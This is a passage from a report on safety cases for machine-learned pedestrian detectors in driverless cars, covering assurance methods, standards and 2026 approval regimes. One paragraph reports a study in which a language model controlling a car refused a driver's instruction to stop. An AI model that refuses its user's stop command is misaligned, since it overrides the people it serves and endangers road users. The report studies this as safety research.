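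In the AMLAS scoping pattern, the validity of the allocated requirement is an assumption that the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify. This division is reasonable, but an assessor who receives only the AMLAS argument has seen no evidence for that assumption, which was false for the Uber car in Tempe.

A tidy diagram can also hide a weak argument. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, note that GSN helps people present an argument but offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Engineers sometimes draw the diagram after making the decisions it documents. Chen and colleagues also write that AMLAS evidence takes a lot of work to produce, that the method has few software tools, and that it concentrates on development more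 than on what happens afterwards.

Used honestly, GSN makes gaps easy to see. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) drew an argument for a car in which a large language model turns the driver's spoken commands into steering and speed control. They divided the hazard of delayed steering into two branches, one for a model that doesn't do what people intend and one for a model that responds too slowly. They marked several goals as incomplete, including one on a safety monitor, because it is unclear how such a monitor would work. Their experiments supported this caution, as one model refused an instruction to stop and some others took many seconds to respond. A manufacturer's drafts should show gaps like these, but it can't submit the safety case for approval until it closes them.

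### How Assurance 2.0 records doubts

A conventional safety case contains the reasons to believe a claim. Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also includes *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The team must refute each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. A *side claim* states what must be true for a step to be valid.

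Assurance 2.0 allows five kinds of step. The examples below apply them to the pedestrian detector.

| Kind of step | Example | Side claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion: make a claim more specific | "In time" becomes "before the car is within 23 metres" | The car can stop in 23 metres | On a wet road, braking at 4 m/s², it needs 31 metres |
| Substitution: replace one claim with another | Results on the workstation stand for results in the car | The two versions agree within the tolerance | The car's code resizes images differently |
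| Decomposition: divide a claim into parts | Pedestrians are divided into slices | The slices include everyone | People in wheelchairs fit none of them |
| Calculation: derive a number | 30,000 encounters without a failure give a limit of 10⁻⁴ | The encounters are independent | The same 1,500 people appear 20 times each |
| Evidence incorporation: connect a claim to data | A test report supports the miss rate | The labels are correct | Labellers overlooked people in dark coats |

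SMIRK's team could have benefited from this. An obvious defeater for its monitor is that some real pedestrians don't resemble the training data. To refute that, someone would have had to count how many times the monitor rejected each human figure.

The main difficulty is finding the defeaters, since the people who built an argument tend to miss its flaws. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0, along with measuring confidence and managing the doubts that remain. To make the search systematic, they propose dividing the development of a self-driving vehicle into three phases (requirements engineering, verification and validation, and post-deployment) and each phase into its lifecycle steps. At each step, they look for defeaters in six categories borrowed from factory quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment.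 Engineers enter the results in spreadsheet templates, from which software is meant to draw the diagrams.

For the step of labelling images, the team might ask under "man" how well it trained the labellers, and under "measurement" how it counted their errors. The grid is a good checklist, but filling every cell shows only that somebody considered every category. Chen and colleagues also want the claims to be mutually exclusive, which makes it harder to place a danger that arises from several parts at once. The Uber crash in Tempe arose this way, so an assessor should add defeaters that span several cells.

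Bloomfield and Rushby aim for *indefeasible* confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe. This is probably unattainable for a pedestrian detector, because a handful of children it failed to detect could overturn the judgement at any time. A more modest use of the idea is to list in advance the discoveries that would overturn the judgement.

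### What UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 add

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for evaluating products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. Underwriters Laboratories first published it in 2020. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of that case, but sets no road test or acceptable crash rate. It contains long lists of topics that the safety case has to address, including machine learning, and examples of mistakes to avoid. The lists are most useful for the first and fifth premises, where the greatest danger is that the team hasn't thought of something.

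UL 4600 also calls for *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds on the road. For the pedestrian detector, one indicator could be how often the lidar detects a person the camera network missed. If this happens more often than the rate predicted in the safety case, at least one premise is false, and the team can find out before anyone gets hurt.

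The stopping requirement needs its own indicators because the distance to the vehicle ahead, though a good indicator of crashes, reveals little about pedestrians. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, describes October 2026 research by the European Commission on indicators, which used a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832.

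The 2025 technical specification ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of whole automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4. According to Chen and colleagues, it extends ISO 26262 to cars in which the driver is no longer the fallback and incorporates the principles of ISO 21448. It treats AI algorithms as software components that need safety documents and validation, in line with ISO/PAS 8800. This partly answers the Swedish workshop participants' question about how to classify a network but doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Its main contribution is to connect the safety argument for the network to the safety argument for the car, including what happens when the network fails and nobody is ready to take over.

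The British-based MISRA group has similarly widened its guidance. Its 2019 guidelines covered only the safety argument that ISO 26262 requires, while its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) addresses preventing harm by highly and fully automated vehicles.

### Whether a network can carry a high ASIL

The pedestrian detector inherits ASIL D from its safety goal, and engineers disagree about whether any evidence could show that a trained network meets that level.

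Englund and colleagues wanted the safety claim to rest entirely on the safety cage, with no ASIL assigned to the network. Gleirscher and colleagues likewise won't rely on neural networks alone in driverless trains. The argument for this is that engineers can't review a weight file or measure its coverage as ASIL D requires.

The aviation committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 puts more trust in the development process, except for the most dangerous functions. In favor of this view, reviews don't prove conventional code correct either, but engineers have decades of experience with conventional code developed to high safety levels. They have no comparable evidence that networks developed under AMLAS or a similar process miss fewer pedestrians.

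Others rely on measured failure rates, as Salay and colleagues do in ISCaP. Chen and colleagues describe a framework by Dong and colleagues that estimates a learned component's reliability, states the uncertainty, and builds both into the safety argument. This approach takes a lot of testing, and because an ASIL for software is not a failure rate, even an excellent test result doesn't translate into an ASIL.

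Process evidence and tests can, in principle, support each other. Suppose a good development process makes an assessor 90% confident that a detector fails at most once in 10,000 encounters, and the only alternative is that it fails once in 1,000. The probability of the higher failure rate falls from 10% to 0.7% after 3,000 encounters without a failure, which is a tenth of the number required by the rule of three.

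This calculation generously assumes the 90%, which has no measured basis, and a bad detector that fails ten times in 10,000 encounters. If that detector failed twice instead, the same test would reduce the probability of having the bad detector only from 10% to 7.6%. A team that wants credit for its process would need to show how detectors developed in the same way have performed.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm argue that a component rated QM can still need safety analysis, contrary to what some engineers conclude from the first view. Their example is a driver-assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel when a perception network classifies the road as suitable. If the network wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible.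 The ISO 21448 analysis of the same function found a hazard that could cause severe injuries (S2) and that drivers can normally, but not always, control (C2). ISO 21448 therefore requires an assessment of the remaining risk, whatever the ASIL. Abbaspour and colleagues respond by requiring diverse ways of sensing whether the car is in its ODD.

The QM rating in this example also depends on the driving situation being rare. In the ASIL table that Abbaspour and colleagues print, S2 and C2 lead to ASIL A or B if the situation is more common. A function designed for divided highways is outside its ODD on every ordinary street, so an assessor should ask why the team considered the situation rare.

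The first view isn't enough for the driverless car, because no simple monitor can meet the requirement to stop for people about to step into the road. If the network were labelled QM, nothing would demonstrably meet that requirement. It seems more honest to make two separate claims. The inference software and the lidar code can carry ASIL D in the usual sense. For the network, the team should state a measured failure rate with its confidence, slices and ODD, and support it with the evidence about data and training. Calling that package "ASIL D" would suggest that someone had reviewed the weights as they would review code.

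### What "certified" means in December 2026

Manufacturers and suppliers use the word "certified" for several different things, and in most of them nobody outside the company examines the network itself.

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify products, so private assessment companies issue ISO 26262 certificates, often for a development process, a software tool or a chip. The standard requires a functional safety assessment, which at ASIL D must come from someone independent of the department that developed the product, though that person can work for the same company. The 2018 edition, which is still in force, has no requirements specific to trained models. An "ASIL D" certificate for a chip and its software library may therefore show that the arithmetic is trustworthy without showing that the network recognises pedestrians. An assessor should read the certificate's scope and conditions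 of use before giving it any weight in the safety case.

**European type approval.** In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require documentation demonstrating that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to its occupants and other road users. They also cover the manufacturer's safety management system, the scenarios that its safety concept has to address, the credibility of its simulations and the data it must report from cars in use.

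The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment now in force, removed the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). For other driverless uses, the EU route has been a *small series* scheme, which exempts vehicles from certain rules if their number stays low.

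The approval tests assess the whole system's behaviour. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, finds that the scenario tests do not examine the mechanisms of specific components. He argues that the approval process never resolves the uncertainty about such systems but defers it to monitoring after the sale, which makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment. The criticism is fair about rare failures, but no amount of testing before the sale could remove that uncertainty completely, so it is better to ask whether the manufacturer has stated how large it is.

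Systems that a driver must supervise follow different rules. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), EU member states may vote on 15 December on whether to approve Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Approval would not mean that the car is safe without an attentive driver.

**The UN regulation on automated driving systems.** In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for automated driving, UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is meant for places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan. The United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, so nobody can hold an approval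 under it in December 2026.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the draft regulation that went to the vote, which centers on the safety case. The manufacturer must show, with claims, arguments and evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the approval authority reviews the case. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer therefore has to justify where it chooses to end its traces, and two authorities could judge the same choice differently.

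The regulation itself has a traceability problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in September 2026 that some of its requirements have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa.

The rules on AI are still developing too. A UN group is preparing a reference document on AI in regulated safety systems, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* lists insufficient documentation and traceability among the risks that affect the whole lifecycle. In October 2026, Japan proposed discussing end-to-end networks, citing the difficulty of seeing how they reach decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. A new working group first meets on 7 December and has until January 2029 to draft amendments.

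Retraining is likely to be contentious. One UN paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises treats a retrained model as a new version of the system that must be validated, verified and assessed again. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through an audited management system instead, partly to avoid having to renew approval each time a model changes. This would reduce the burden of frequent updates. But careful inspections didn't reveal the problem with SMIRK's monitor, so somebody should test every new set of weights even if authorities stop approving every update.

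In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, without prior approval. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal standard covers the safety of automated driving as such, so a manufacturer's certification doesn't show how well a network detects pedestrians. Some states, including California, require a permit for driverless cars.

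The United States takes part in the second UN instrument, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which has similar content but binds no country until that country writes it into its own rules. The draft regulation requires a valid safety case, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the draft and on possible conflicts with American standards. In July, NHTSA also began work on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and it will accept comments until 31 July 2027. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency spent the first half of the year pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers. In December 2026, a company can therefore sell an automated car in the United States without showing its safety case to a federal official.

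### Questions for any endpoint

Whichever regime applies, and wherever the trace ends, an assessor can ask the team:

1. Which exact versions of the requirement, the data, the weights and the test does this trace connect?
2. Which of the six premises does this endpoint support, and where is the evidence for the others?
3. How could the car still hit a pedestrian if everything at this endpoint were in order?
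4. What result would have made you reject the network, and did you write it down before the test?
5. Which group of pedestrians has the worst result, and how many different people were in that group?
6. Who looked for failures, and had they helped to build the system?
7. If this evidence is wrong, what will reveal the error on the road before someone is hurt?
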